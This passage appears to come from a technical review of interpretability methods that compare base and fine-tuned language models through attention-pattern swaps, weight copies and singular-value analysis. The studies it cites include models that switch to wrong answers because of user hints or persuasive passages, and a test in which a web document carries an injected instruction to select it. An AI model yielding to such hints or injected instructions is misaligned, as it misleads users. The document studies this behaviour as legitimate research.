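- Attention between identical words mostly fell from layer 11 onwards. It rose in the last layer, but probably only because many tokens there attend mainly to themselves.

These changes roughly coincide with the layers where the attention updates matter most. Perlman and colleagues kept the fine-tuned MLPs but restored the base model's attention matrices outside a six-layer window, then measured how highly the model ranked the relevant document. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the base model scored 0.199 and the fully fine-tuned model 0.911. Keeping the attention updates only in a window within layers 10 to 18 raised the score by more than 0.4 over the base model. Across windows, the gain in score had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the increase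 in attention to rare words and 0.71 with the increase in attention from document to query.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look because neighbouring windows share five of their six layers, so the 27 windows amount to about five independent ones. With windows of three or four layers, the correlation for rare words drops to about 0.8. The gain of 0.4 also includes whatever the fine-tuned MLPs contribute on their own.

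Restoring a layer's attention matrices reverts its QK and OV circuits together. Layers 10 to 18 might therefore matter because their heads now attend to rare words, or because they write something more useful from the words they attend to. Perlman and colleagues acknowledge that trends in attention don't establish a causal mechanism. Their measure also excludes the sink, so it misses any attention that moves from the sink to the rest of the text in the same proportions as before.

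### Singular values before and after post-training

Comparing weights has one clear advantage over comparing attention maps because it covers the value and output matrices. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as $W=U\Sigma V^{\top}$. The columns of $V$ are input directions, the columns of $U$ are output directions, and each singular value in $\Sigma$ is the gain from one input direction to the matching output direction.

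They compared four base models with instruction-tuned versions and with "reasoning" versions, which were trained to imitate a larger model's long worked solutions. The table gives the average ratio of new to old singular values for the largest 90% of them.

| Base model | Version | Query | Key | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
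| | Reasoning | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| | Reasoning | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Reasoning | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Reasoning | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.40 |

In the reasoning models, the gains of the output matrices rose by 36% to 41%, while those of the other three matrices stayed within 5% of their old values. If the matrices had changed only in scale, attention scores would be slightly smaller, and the OV circuits would write about 1.3 to 1.4 times as strongly from the same inputs. This increase seems to match what the amplification reading predicts for the OV circuit.

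But the increase is uniform. Within each reasoning model, the output ratio has a standard deviation of at most 0.02 across layers and singular values, and it is similar in all four models. If fine-tuning had taught particular heads to write more strongly, we would expect some layers to change more than others. He and Cao took their base models from DeepSeek's work on distilling its reasoning model into smaller ones, so a shared training recipe may explain the uniformity. They also decomposed each layer's matrices whole, which pools all the heads in the layer.

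The instruction-tuned models show no amplification. The gains hardly moved in two of them and fell by about 10% in all four matrices in the other two. He and Cao interpret the scaling as a change in the temperature of attention, or how sharply it concentrates on the top-scoring tokens. This makes sense for the query and key matrices, because multiplying both by 0.91 multiplies the attention scores by about 0.82, which would turn weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) into roughly (0.47, 0.31, 0.22). But the output matrix acts after the softmax, so changing its gain can't alter its own head's attention pattern.

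Stable singular values don't rule out a new mechanism, either. Adding a component to a matrix can't move any singular value by more than the component's largest singular value. Fine-tuning could therefore make a head write weakly along a direction it had never used while barely changing the singular values.

### Rotated singular vectors

He and Cao also found that post-training rotated the input and output singular vectors of each matrix in nearly the same way, so that $U_1\approx U_0R$ and $V_1\approx V_0R$ for a single rotation $R$. In the two descendants of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, undoing the rotation on only one side of the attention matrices reduced accuracy to 0% on four benchmarks. Applying the other side's rotation in its place recovered most of the lost performance. They conclude that post-training reorients the base model's "semantic space" while preserving its structure, and report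 the same pattern in models trained with RL.

There is a more mundane explanation. When two singular values are close together, even a small change to the matrix can thoroughly mix their singular vectors, and it mixes them in nearly the same way on both sides. Let $E$ be the change to the matrix and $M=U_0^{\top}EV_0$. To first order, the rotations between directions $i$ and $j$ on the two sides have an average of

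$$\frac{M_{ij}+M_{ji}}{2(\sigma_j-\sigma_i)}$$

and a difference of

$$\frac{M_{ij}-M_{ji}}{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}.$$

The first expression becomes large when $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are close, while the second stays small as long as the change is small compared with the singular values. Large weight matrices have many closely spaced singular values, so we should therefore expect a nearly shared rotation from almost any small update, including one that added a new mechanism.

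This would also explain why undoing the rotation on one side does so much damage, since it pairs input directions with the wrong output directions. He and Cao mainly compare against a separately pretrained model, whose weights differ far more. A random change as large as the one fine-tuning makes would be a better control.

### The LoRA amplification factor

An older measurement has amplification in its name. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wanted to know how the correction $\Delta W$ that training learns relates to the matrix $W$ it corrects. They took the top $r$ singular directions of $\Delta W$ and measured how much of $W$ lies along them. The amplification factor is

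$$\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F}{\lVert U^{\top}WV\rVert_F},$$

where $U$ and $V$ contain those directions and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a correction of rank 4 in GPT-3, the numerator was 6.91 and the denominator 0.32, so the factor was about 22.

The matrix was a query matrix, so the factor concerns where heads attend. Even a perfect rescaling of that matrix would not show that heads write anything more strongly.

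A high factor also doesn't show that the correction amplifies something the matrix already did. The factor grows as the denominator shrinks, so it is highest when the original matrix does almost nothing along the new directions. Hu and colleagues found that only 0.02 of $W$ lay along random directions, where a correction of the same size would have had a factor of about 350. The denominator itself is better evidence for amplification, since 0.32 is sixteen times the value for random directions. It is still a small fraction of the 21.67 along the matrix's own four strongest directions, so the correction strengthened directions that were present in the query matrix but weak.

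The result depends heavily on the rank chosen. With a rank of 64, the factor was only about 2. The factor is a ratio of two matrix norms, so it can rise because the correction uses directions in which the base matrix was weak. It therefore can't measure how much task-specific information a model has learned, although *Maintaining Structural Integrity in Parameter Spaces for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) describes it as a widely adopted way to evaluate this.

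### When the weights stay the same but attention changes

Changes in earlier layers can shift a head's attention pattern, and comparing the head's own weights before and after fine-tuning can't reveal this. He and Cao seem to have observed such a shift. Reducing the scale of the output matrices spread attention more evenly in the Llama-based reasoning models but hardly changed it in the Qwen-based ones. A head's output matrix can't affect its own attention pattern, so the change in the Llama-based models must have reached later heads through the residual stream.

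A correction to a query matrix has no effect on a prompt if the head's inputs have no component along the directions the correction acts on. Weight differences therefore have to be applied to real inputs to show what changed in a head's behaviour.

Inherited changes also complicate Perlman and colleagues' experiment. Restoring a head's base matrices may not restore its base-model attention pattern, because the head still reads from a residual stream that fine-tuned MLPs have altered.

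## How are attention patterns frozen while output-value circuits are swapped, and the reverse?

Transferring the attention pattern instead of the matrices that produce it avoids this problem. The recipient model then attends exactly as the donor does, regardless of what its earlier layers wrote, and the rest of the model uses its own weights. Researchers can transfer content the same way, which lets them combine one checkpoint's attention pattern with the other's content.

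### The four-way swap

The procedure needs two checkpoints with the same architecture and a prompt that both read as the same tokens.

1. Run the base model on the prompt. For each head under study, record the attention pattern after the softmax, and the value vectors. Multiplying the value vectors by the head's output matrix gives the content.
2. Do the same with the fine-tuned model.
3. Run the base model again, replacing the head's output with each of the four products of a recorded pattern and recorded content. Everything else uses the base model's weights.
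4. Repeat step 3 in the fine-tuned model.
5. Measure the behaviour in every run, for example as the probability of the option the user suggested.

| Pattern | Content | Run inside the base model | Run inside the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | Ordinary base model | Whole head restored to base |
| Fine-tuned | Base | Pattern swap: is the new pattern sufficient? | Content swap: is the new content necessary? |
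| Base | Fine-tuned | Content swap: is the new content sufficient? | Pattern swap: is the new pattern necessary? |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | Whole head transplanted | Ordinary fine-tuned model |

Adding fine-tuned components to the base model and removing them from the fine-tuned model can give different results. If the new pattern and the new content are each enough to change the answer, adding either one to the base model changes it, but removing either one from the fine-tuned model has no effect. If the answer changes only when both are present, adding just one to the base model has no effect, but removing either one from the fine-tuned model undoes the change. These cases are the behavioural counterparts of the interaction term, and a researcher who runs only one direction will miss them.

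In pseudocode, for one head:

```
function run(model, tokens, pattern=None, content=None):
    run the model up to the head's layer
    x = the head's input at every position
    A = pattern if given, else softmax(scores(x))
    C = content if given, else [W_O W_V x_j for each token j]
    replace the head's output with A · C
    run the remaining layers
    return behaviour, A, C

s0, A0, C0 = run(base, tokens)
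s1, A1, C1 = run(tuned, tokens)

# sufficiency: put the change into the base model
run(base, tokens, pattern=A1)
run(base, tokens, content=C1)
run(base, tokens, pattern=A1, content=C1)

# necessity: take the change out of the fine-tuned model
run(tuned, tokens, pattern=A0)
run(tuned, tokens, content=C0)
run(tuned, tokens, pattern=A0, content=C0)

# check: this must return s0
run(base, tokens, pattern=A0, content=C0)
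```

When only one head is swapped, recording the recipient's own half and recomputing it give the same result, because nothing before the head has changed. The choice matters when the swap covers several layers. New patterns in layer 10 change the input to layer 11, so the recipient's own content in layer 11 differs from what it was in the ordinary run. Recomputing that content captures all the consequences of the swap, while holding it at the recorded values isolates the effect of the patterns.

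The same choice arises for content swaps, where later heads may respond by attending elsewhere. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that freezing the attention weights separates every path that runs through them from the paths that run through the values.

Attention patterns can take up a lot of storage. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces about a billion attention weights on a 1,000-token prompt, or about 2 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. One way to avoid storing them all is to run both models side by side, one layer at a time, and copy each pattern across as it is computed. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses such a two-model setup during training, where a model retrains from its original starting weights while receiving the attention patterns that an already trained copy produces on the same samples.

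There is good evidence that swapping in an attention pattern from another run changes where a head reads without transferring that run's content. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) tests this on two looped transformers, which pass a text through the same layers several times. The task is to follow links between symbols. In the donor run, the model is at C, and the prompt links C to D. In the recipient run, it is at A, and the prompt links A to B and C to E. Swapping in the donor's attention pattern should make the recipient look up C in its own prompt and answer E, while swapping in the heads' whole output should make it answer D. The pattern swap produced E in 78% of cases in one model and 71% in the other. The output swap produced D in 81% and 94%, respectively.

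### A worked specification

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, define each patch precisely enough to serve as a template. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, using images made of a strip of four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside it. For example, the recipient run's prompt might ask for the letter inside the star, while the donor run's prompt asks for the letter inside the heart. The donor image has the same shapes in a different order, with different letters. The two prompts have the same length and differ only in one token, the shape's name.

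- A query patch replaces a head's query with the donor's, after normalization and rotary position encoding.
- A key patch recomputes the head's scores for the image tokens, using the recipient's query and the donor's keys. Scores for text tokens and all values stay the same.
- A value patch keeps the recipient's attention weights. For each token in a chosen set, it swaps the recipient's value vector for the donor's, so the head's output changes by the difference between the two vectors times that token's attention weight.
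- An output patch replaces the head's whole output, just before the output matrix.

The table gives the results at the position of the shape's name, where a small group of heads identifies the matching panel. In every row, the model then reads the letter from its own image.

| Patch | Panel whose letter the recipient gives | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | The heart in its own image | 81.0% |
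| Image keys of 8 heads | Where the donor's image has its star | 83.1% |
| Queries and keys of both sets | Where the donor's image has its heart | 95.0% |
| Image values of 16 heads | Its original panel | 95.4% |

The queries carry the request and the keys carry the layout. Gandikota and colleagues explain the result in the last row by saying that the values carry a panel's location, which is the same in both images. A value patch can therefore have no effect even when the values matter, because the donor and recipient share the property that the values carry.

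These patches need two alterations before they can be used between checkpoints. Patching only the queries pairs one model's queries with the other's keys, which is risky because fine-tuning may have changed queries and keys together. Patching both avoids this mismatch. Gupta and colleagues confirmed that swapping queries and keys together reproduced their pattern swap exactly.

The value patch needs more care. It works on vectors that have yet to pass through the output matrix, which is fine when both runs share that matrix. Between checkpoints, with $r$ for the recipient and $d$ for the donor, the content swap is

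$$h'=h^r+\sum_j A^r_j\left(W_O^d v^d_j-W_O^r v^r_j\right).$$

Transferring only the value vectors gives $W_O^r v^d_j$, which neither model would produce, and leaves out any change fine-tuning made to the output matrix. In the reasoning models that He and Cao compared, the output matrix was the only one of the four attention matrices whose gain rose, so a value swap could miss most of the change in strength.

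### Recorded activations or copied weights?

Swapping recorded activations measures the effect of a change but doesn't show where the change came from. The donor's attention pattern depends on both its QK circuit and the inputs from its earlier layers. Copying weights instead excludes the donor's inputs, because the copied matrices act on inputs from the recipient's own earlier layers.

| Method | Taken from the donor | Is inherited change included? |
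|---|---|---|
| Pattern swap | Recorded patterns | Yes, for the pattern |
| Content swap | Recorded content | Yes, for the content |
| QK weight copy | Query and key matrices | No |
| OV weight copy | Value and output matrices | No, but later heads may attend differently |
| OV weight copy with patterns held | Value and output matrices | No, and no head can attend differently |

If a researcher copies weights in several layers at once, the copied weights in later layers act on the output of those in earlier layers. The "no" in the table therefore refers only to changes from parts of the donor that were not copied.

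Comparing a pattern swap with a QK weight copy indicates whether a head attends differently because of its own matrices. Suppose the pattern swap moves the base model 60% of the way to the fine-tuned model's behaviour and the QK copy moves it 10%. The new pattern may come mostly from changes in the head's inputs, or the new matrices may work only on the new inputs. To tell these apart, one can compute the pattern that the base model's QK circuit produces from the fine-tuned model's inputs and swap it into the base model. If this also moves behaviour about 60% of the way, the pattern shift comes from the inputs.

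The last method in the table copies the donor's value and output matrices into the recipient while freezing every head's attention pattern, in every layer, as recorded in the recipient's ordinary run. The new content can then affect the answer only through values and MLPs. If the patterns aren't frozen, later heads may attend elsewhere, so the result mixes changes in where heads attend with changes in what they write. Running the copy with and without freezing and subtracting the results gives the part of the effect that passes through changes in later attention patterns.

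*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) uses plain weight copies to study a transformer without MLPs that loses old facts when it trains on new ones. This training shifts the model's final activations for all the old facts in a common direction. Restoring the original value and output matrices removed 84% of the shift, while restoring the query and key matrices removed 11%. The shares need not add up to 100%, since each comes from a separate run in which everything else stays fine-tuned. This points strongly to the OV side, though in any model with several layers, part of the effect of restoring OV matrices can pass through later heads' attention.

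*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes much coarser copies, exchanging whole blocks of layers between base and SFT models in both directions. These swaps can show at what depth a change matters, but they move QK circuits, OV circuits and MLPs together.

### Copying weights at some tokens only

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, choose for each token which components to copy from the fine-tuned model, whereas an ordinary weight copy applies to the whole prompt. A mask $\gamma_c(t)$ is 1 if component $c$ uses the fine-tuned weights for token $t$, and 0 if it uses the base weights. The model processes the prompt one token at a time. Before each token, the software loads the fine-tuned weights that the mask selects, and afterwards it restores the base weights.

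The keys and values from earlier tokens stay in memory, so a later token that runs entirely on base weights can still attend to keys and values that fine-tuned weights produced.

Nief and colleagues studied where models retrieve facts they learned in fine-tuning. They trained four models of 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters on about 10,000 short texts about invented films, then gave them prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". They counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the model's five most likely. Using the fine-tuned weights only on the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except those two places left accuracy near zero, about the same as the base model's. In some cases, using them at just one of the two places gave fair accuracy. Gemma, for example, reached 53% with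 the last token alone.

A second experiment, which uses two fine-tuned models, more directly concerns the parts of a head. The "task" model was trained on each pair of actors in only one order, and the "relation" model on both. Language models that learn a fact in one order usually fail to produce it in the other, so the task model had learned the form of the question but could not produce the answer.

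Nief and colleagues then copied parts of the relation model into the task model at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, copying the output matrices and the MLPs worked nearly as well as copying all of the attention weights and the MLPs. Copying the MLPs without the output matrices lowered accuracy by 29%. So once a model attends suitably for the task, learning a new fact seems to require changing what its heads write but hardly changing its queries and keys.

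The experiment tests facts about films, and its results may not carry over to habits such as agreeing with the user. It also moves an output matrix without its value matrix, so it tests only half of an OV circuit. This probably doesn't matter here, because both models come from the same base and their value vectors should still align.

### When heads share key and value matrices

In grouped-query attention, several heads share key and value matrices. This complicates copying weights for a single head, because replacing one value matrix changes what every head in the group writes.

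Pattern swaps avoid this problem because every query head has its own pattern. Content swaps also avoid it if the researcher computes the content separately for each head. Gandikota and colleagues' key patch avoids it by recomputing one head's scores and leaving the shared keys unchanged. When copying weights, a researcher can give each query head its own duplicate of the shared matrices and edit only the target head's duplicate. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, notes that TransformerLens, a software library for studying transformers, makes these duplicates automatically.

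Gupta and colleagues copied the query and output matrices of selected heads, which belong to single heads. The resulting circuits multiply one model's query matrix by the other's key matrix, and one model's output matrix by the other's value matrix. If such a copy has no effect, copying the complete circuits might still have one. They also copied the shared key and value matrices in separate runs, and in others a whole attention layer, which keeps the matrices in each pair together.

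### Positions, biases and normalization

A recorded attention pattern already includes the effect of rotary position encoding, so a pattern swap needs no correction for it. Query and key patches must use vectors from the same positions in both runs, taken at the same stage, either before or after the rotation. Copying QK weights alone requires both models to rotate by the same angles. Developers sometimes change these angles when they fine-tune a model for longer texts, and then the new settings must be copied along with the matrices.

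Some models add bias terms to the queries, keys and values. A value bias $b_V$ adds the same vector, $W_O b_V$, to every token's content, so it belongs with the OV circuit. A query bias belongs with the QK circuit. Without rotary encoding, a key bias would have no effect because it would add the same amount to every score for a given query, but rotation makes its contribution depend on position. A bias added after the output matrix belongs to the whole layer, so a single-head swap should leave it unchanged.

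The normalization before an attention layer usually includes a learned scale for each entry of the residual stream, and the same scales affect the queries, keys and values. If fine-tuning changed these scales, copying the value and output matrices will miss part of the change in what the heads write. The simplest remedy is to multiply the scales into the query, key and value matrices before copying.

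Gemma-2 and OLMo-2 also normalize the attention layer's combined output before adding it to the residual stream. In these models, replacing one head's output slightly rescales what the layer's other heads write. A swap should replace the head's output before the normalization.

### Templates, tokenizers and answers of different length

Chat models are fine-tuned on a template with special tokens that mark whose turn it is, but base models often haven't learned to use these tokens. The choice of format can reverse the difference that a swap is meant to explain. Gupta and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version on questions that both answered correctly without a hint. In the chat template, a wrong hint changed the base model's answer on none of 40 questions and the tuned model's on 47.5%. In plain text, it changed the base model's answer on 75.1% of 173 questions and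 the tuned model's on 58.4%.

Both models must at least receive the same list of tokens. Some templates add an extra token at the start, which moves every later token by one position and may serve as an attention sink. Comparing two post-training checkpoints that share a template avoids most of these difficulties. Gupta and colleagues do this when they swap attention patterns between DPO and RL checkpoints. If the tokenizers differ, a row of attention weights from one model has no direct counterpart in the other, and the researcher must match up the tokens or choose a different pair.

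Generated answers raise a similar problem, because the two models no longer have the same input once they generate different tokens. The easiest solution is to measure behaviour at one position before that happens. Gupta and colleagues used the scores of the option letters at the last token of the prompt. These scores agreed with the models' generated answers on 94% to 100% of prompts for the chat models they tested. For base models in plain text, agreement was only 60% to 93% in the main comparison, so the method is less reliable for them.

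For longer answers, one can give both models the same fixed text and compare the probabilities they assign to it. The twin set-up also allows the recipient to generate freely while the donor processes each new token and supplies the attention pattern.

### The transferred fraction

The transferred fraction $M$ expresses the result of a swap as a share of the difference between the two models. If $S$ is the behaviour, then

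$$M=\frac{S_{\text{swap}}-S_{\text{recipient}}}{S_{\text{donor}}-S_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

For example, suppose a hint raises the probability of the hinted option by $S=0.30$ in the base model and $S=0.50$ in the fine-tuned one. Giving the base model the fine-tuned model's patterns raises its $S$ to 0.42, so $M=0.12/0.20=0.6$. Giving the fine-tuned model the base model's patterns lowers its $S$ to 0.36, so $M=0.14/0.20=0.7$. A value above 1 means the recipient's $S$ moved past the donor's, and a negative value means it moved away from the donor's. The fractions for a pattern swap and a content swap need not add up to 1, because the two changes interact and later layers respond nonlinearly.

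$M$ becomes unstable when the two models behave alike. In the example, an error of 0.01 in the difference between the models would put $M$ for the first swap between 0.57 and 0.63. If the models differed by only 0.02 and the swap moved the recipient by 0.012, $M$ would again be 0.6, but the same error would put it between 0.4 and 1.2.

In one of Gupta and colleagues' tests, which scaled the attention to the hint instead of swapping patterns, the two checkpoints differed by about 0.06. On 24 questions, $M$ was 0.51 with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 1.00, which is compatible with anything from about a third of the difference to all of it. Wessel treats a similar ratio as uninformative because the effect in its denominator was only seven percentage points.

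Averaging $S$ over all questions before dividing helps, since the denominator may be close to zero on single questions. Setting thresholds in advance also helps. Gupta and colleagues counted $M$ of at least 0.6 as substantial transfer, 0.3 to 0.6 as partial transfer, and anything lower, or with an interval that included zero, as no transfer.

$M$ can mislead when a pattern shift and a content shift offset each other, as can the percentages in a split of a head's output. If the two models behave almost identically, $M$ for either swap alone may be very large or have the wrong sign, so the raw values of $S$ should be reported with it.

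### Checks on a swap

A model that receives its own recorded attention patterns must behave exactly as before. In this test, Gupta and colleagues' checkpoints reproduced their ordinary logits to four decimal places. Gandikota and colleagues confirmed that their patching code, with no patch applied, matched an ordinary run to within 0.00007. They used 32-bit precision and a slower implementation of attention that exposes every attention weight. Faster implementations never store the full pattern, so it can't be replaced.

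Swapping random heads or layers controls for the general disturbance that a swap causes. Gandikota and colleagues matched each selected head with a random head from the same layer. Replacing the outputs of their 16 selected heads produced the predicted answer in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads. In swaps between checkpoints, a random head may have barely changed during fine-tuning, so swapping it would have almost no effect, however important the head is. A fairer control would use heads that changed by about the same amount as the selected heads.

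Random sets can also include components that are involved in the behaviour. Some of Gupta and colleagues' first random sets of layers changed behaviour about as much as the layers under test. Those sets contained the layer with the main head that passes on the hinted answer. The researchers left that layer out of their second round of controls.

An experiment in which copying weights has no effect needs a positive control. Gupta and colleagues found that copying base weights into a few heads of a fine-tuned model hardly changed how often it followed hints. But copying just the first two MLPs from the SFT model into the base model raised the base model's rate of following hints from 21% to 57%. This shows that the copying procedure worked, though not that copying only a few heads would have revealed a change in them.

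A swap might also succeed by importing the donor's finished answer. Wessel controlled for this in a task where the model continues a pattern such as "A B A" with arbitrary words. She copied head outputs from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one. In some runs the two prompts shared words, and in others they shared only the rule. When she transplanted the outputs of the heads that carry the rule, Llama-3.1-8B reached 83% accuracy on one of the two rules with either kind of donor, so those outputs can't have contained only the answer. In a content swap between checkpoints, this risk is greatest in late layers, where the donor's outputs may already contain its answer.

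A swap should preserve the model's correct answers to unrelated prompts. If it damages them, it may be changing behaviour just by making the model worse. In Gupta and colleagues' main pattern swap, the models kept all their correct answers to the questions without hints.

Other heads can also compensate for a swap. Gupta and colleagues found that, in four of five models, disabling the most effective single head reduced hint-following by at most one percentage point more than disabling a random head. But in three models, replacing the outputs of eight heads together reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers. The comparison is inexact because the interventions differ, but it suggests that finding no effect from one head is weak evidence that the head doesn't matter. Researchers can check for compensation by swapping groups of heads, or by holding later attention patterns fixed and seeing whether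 the effect grows.

The mixed model may be in a state that neither checkpoint ever reaches, because its later layers were trained on old patterns with old content or new patterns with new content. This problem is the hardest to rule out. Nief and colleagues found that their grafted models put most of their probability on common words such as "the", and suspected that conflicting features had left the models uncertain. In one example with Gemma, where only the last token used fine-tuned weights, the model gave "John" a probability of 90% and the correct name, "Uta", 0.8%. "Uta" ranked fifth, so the answer counted as correct.

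## What does each result of a swap say about amplification?

The claim that fine-tuning amplifies what the base model already does can mean two things. In the strict version, a head writes the same content as before, multiplied by a gain greater than one, and this multiplication produces the new behaviour. The wide version requires only that the fine-tuned model make more use of material the base model already had, for example because its heads write that material more strongly or attend to it more.

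The strict version implies the wide one, but a result can rule out the strict version without ruling out the wide one. The table lists the possible results of putting the fine-tuned model's patterns and content into the base model. A swap "works" if the transferred fraction $M$ is close to 1.

| What works in the base model | Strict version | Wide version | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pattern, base content | Not needed to explain the effect | Holds for the content, undecided for the attention | Fit the new attention scores to the old ones; copy the QK weights |
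| New content, base pattern | Possible | Possible | Replace the new content with a multiple of the old; copy the OV weights |
| Either one alone | Possible, but not the only route | Possible | Measure logits instead of answers; swap in only part of each change |
| Only both together | Possible as half of the explanation | Possible | Combine the new pattern with a multiple of the old content |
| Neither, even together | Fails as an explanation on its own | Possible only through other components | Swap more heads, then MLPs; test how later layers respond |

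Swaps between checkpoints are rare, so most of the examples below come from swaps between two prompts, or two runs, in one model. Because both runs use the same weights, these experiments can't show what fine-tuning does to a head. They do show what each result looks like in practice and how easy it is to misread.

### The new pattern works with base content

If the base model behaves like the fine-tuned model when given the fine-tuned model's attention patterns, the effect doesn't require a change in content. The head still writes the base model's content, but in different proportions.

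This also limits how large the effect can be. With base content, a head's output is a weighted average of vectors it could already write, so its projection onto a direction $d$ can't exceed the largest projection of any single token's content:

$$d\cdot\sum_j A^1_j c^0_j\;\le\;\max_j\; d\cdot c^0_j .$$

In the first example of a user's opinion, the projected content is 5 and receives 0.2 of the attention, so the head's output is 1. Changing only the attention pattern can raise that output to at most 5. If the fine-tuned head writes 6, its content must have changed, and no swap is needed to show this.

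Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found a case in which the change in attention accounts for most of a head's effect. They gave four models factual questions with four options, preceded by either a neutral sentence or a passage arguing for a wrong option. They kept the cases where the passage changed the model's answer from the right option to the one it argued for. In the run with the passage, they replaced one head's attention pattern with its pattern from the neutral run and left its values unchanged. They did the same for a second task, in which the model picks the best of four web documents and one document contains an added instruction to choose it. The table shows how many percentage points this raised the probability of the original answer, compared with restoring the head's whole output.

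| Head | Questions: pattern only | Questions: whole output | Documents: pattern only | Documents: whole output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 42.1 | 47.4 | 31.9 | 32.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 56.9 | 65.9 | 22.9 | 27.5 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 27.1 | 36.4 | 21.3 | 21.1 |
| Qwen-3 4B, first head | 19.9 | 28.0 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-3 4B, second head | 28.2 | 36.0 | 10.5 | 10.3 |

Swapping the attention pattern alone produces 71% to 89% of the effect of swapping the whole output on the factual questions, and 83% to 102% on the documents. Sun and colleagues attribute this to each head's OV circuit, which copies whichever option the head attends to, and to the four options' tokens, which already carry clearly distinct codes. Both runs therefore contain the content for every answer, and attention selects which is copied.

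"Amplification" is a poor word for this, because the passage made the head write one option's content instead of another's, not more of what it was already writing. Fine-tuning could do the same by making a head attend to the option the user favours instead of the correct one. A pattern swap would then work perfectly with base content, even though fine-tuning had redirected the head rather than amplified what it wrote.

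To mean anything here, the wide version should also require that the base head already attended to the same tokens for the same reason, only less. Fitting the new attention scores to the old ones tests this. If the new scores are a multiple of the old ones, or if attention has only moved out of a sink, the head still ranks the non-sink tokens as it did before. If it now attends most to tokens it used to rank low, its rule for where to attend has changed, and that is a new mechanism even though the content it writes is old.

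*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* shows how much attention alone can change. In its looped transformers, pattern swaps and output swaps led to different answers. In the larger model, Ouro-2.6B, the pattern swap never produced the donor's answer in 256 attempts, so a pattern swap can work without importing that answer.

A second experiment tested Ouro on 256 questions about who has a letter after ten people pass it around for eight steps. The model, which had been trained on at most four steps, answered none correctly. With a trained adjustment to its hidden state, it answered 251 correctly. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 heads from the adjusted run into the unadjusted one gave 248 correct answers, while copying only the values gave none.

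The unadjusted run therefore already contained the content needed for the right answer, even though the model never gave it. A successful pattern swap shows that the recipient had this content, but not that it had a weaker form of the behaviour, which is what most people would take "amplify" to mean.

The same experiment gave a more mixed result in three small looped models. Copying the adjusted patterns raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, compared with 99.7% for the full adjustment, so $M$ was about 0.37. Copying the unadjusted patterns into the adjusted run lowered accuracy to 68.1%, so $M$ was about 0.52. In these models, the pattern accounts for part of the effect, and the rest depends on other changes in the hidden state.

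The limit on what a head can write with base content holds only when a single head is swapped. When a swap covers several layers, the new patterns also change the content that later layers compute. This applies to Gupta and colleagues' six-layer swap, which moved 61% to 73% of the difference between two checkpoints.

#### Whose change is it?

In both the persuasion and the looped experiments, the two runs use the same query and key matrices, so the whole pattern shift is inherited from the head's input. In the persuasion case, Sun and colleagues traced the shift to shallower heads, which attend to keywords in the persuasive passage and write a feature onto the option tokens. The later head's keys then pick up this feature. When they patched the earlier layers but held the later head's attention pattern fixed, much of the effect on the answer disappeared.

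If fine-tuning had strengthened those earlier heads, a pattern swap on the later head would still work. Only a QK weight copy would show that the later head's own circuit hadn't changed.

Changing a head's own weights can produce such a shift too. Sun and colleagues trained a rank-2 correction to the key matrices of these heads, with everything else fixed. On new questions, adding the correction raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points across the four models, and subtracting it lowered accuracy by 31 to 42 points. So a very small change to the keys can have a large effect on behaviour in either direction, with no change to the OV circuit.

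### The new content works with the base pattern

The strict version of amplification requires a content swap to work, at least when the head's attention pattern hasn't changed. But a working swap is far from sufficient, because the swap works whether the new content is the old content made stronger or something the base head never wrote.

To separate them, start with the slope-and-residual fit, which writes the new content as $c^1_j=\lambda c^0_j+r_j$. Then run the base model twice more with its own pattern:

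1. Give the head the content $\lambda c^0_j$. This keeps the change in strength and discards everything else.
2. Give the head the content $c^0_j+r_j$. This keeps everything else and discards the change in strength.

The first run turns out to be very simple. With the base pattern, the head's output becomes

$$\sum_j A^0_j\,(\lambda c^0_j)=\lambda h^0,$$

which is its ordinary output multiplied by $\lambda$. So the strict version makes a blunt prediction: turning up a single dial on the base model's head should reproduce the fine-tuned behaviour.

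The earlier hint raises the probability of the hinted option by 0.30 in the base model and 0.50 in the fine-tuned one. Suppose swapping in the new content raises the hint's effect in the base model to 0.47, so $M=0.85$. If multiplying the head's output by $\lambda$ raises it to 0.45, then $M=0.75$, and the change in strength accounts for most of the content swap's effect, which would be amplification in the strict sense. If multiplying by $\lambda$ raises it only to 0.32, the effect depends on the residual, and the head is writing something new.

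$\lambda$ has to come from the fit to the content vectors. If a researcher adjusts $\lambda$ until the behaviour matches, the test is almost impossible to fail, because scaling up any head that favours the hinted option will eventually make the model follow the hint as often as the fine-tuned model does, whatever fine-tuning changed.

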